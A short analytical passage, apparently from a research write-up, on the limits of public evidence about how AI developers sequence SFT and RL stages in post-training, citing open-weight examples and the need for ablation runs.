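Most of this evidence comes from developers that release model weights and technical reports. *What Broke & Why* describes frontier post-training as a repeating loop of SFT and RL, but its examples are DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose developers publish their stage orders. Companies that release neither weights nor recipes have the same reasons to reuse RL outputs, so some of them probably do. It is unknown how often they switch between the methods, how much data they pass between stages and which loss they use.

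*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, though detailed, omits the composition of the data for its SFT and general RL stages. A published stage order also shows only what a developer chose to do. Measuring what the filtered fine-tuning stage adds would require a second run that skips it and uses that stage's compute for more RL.
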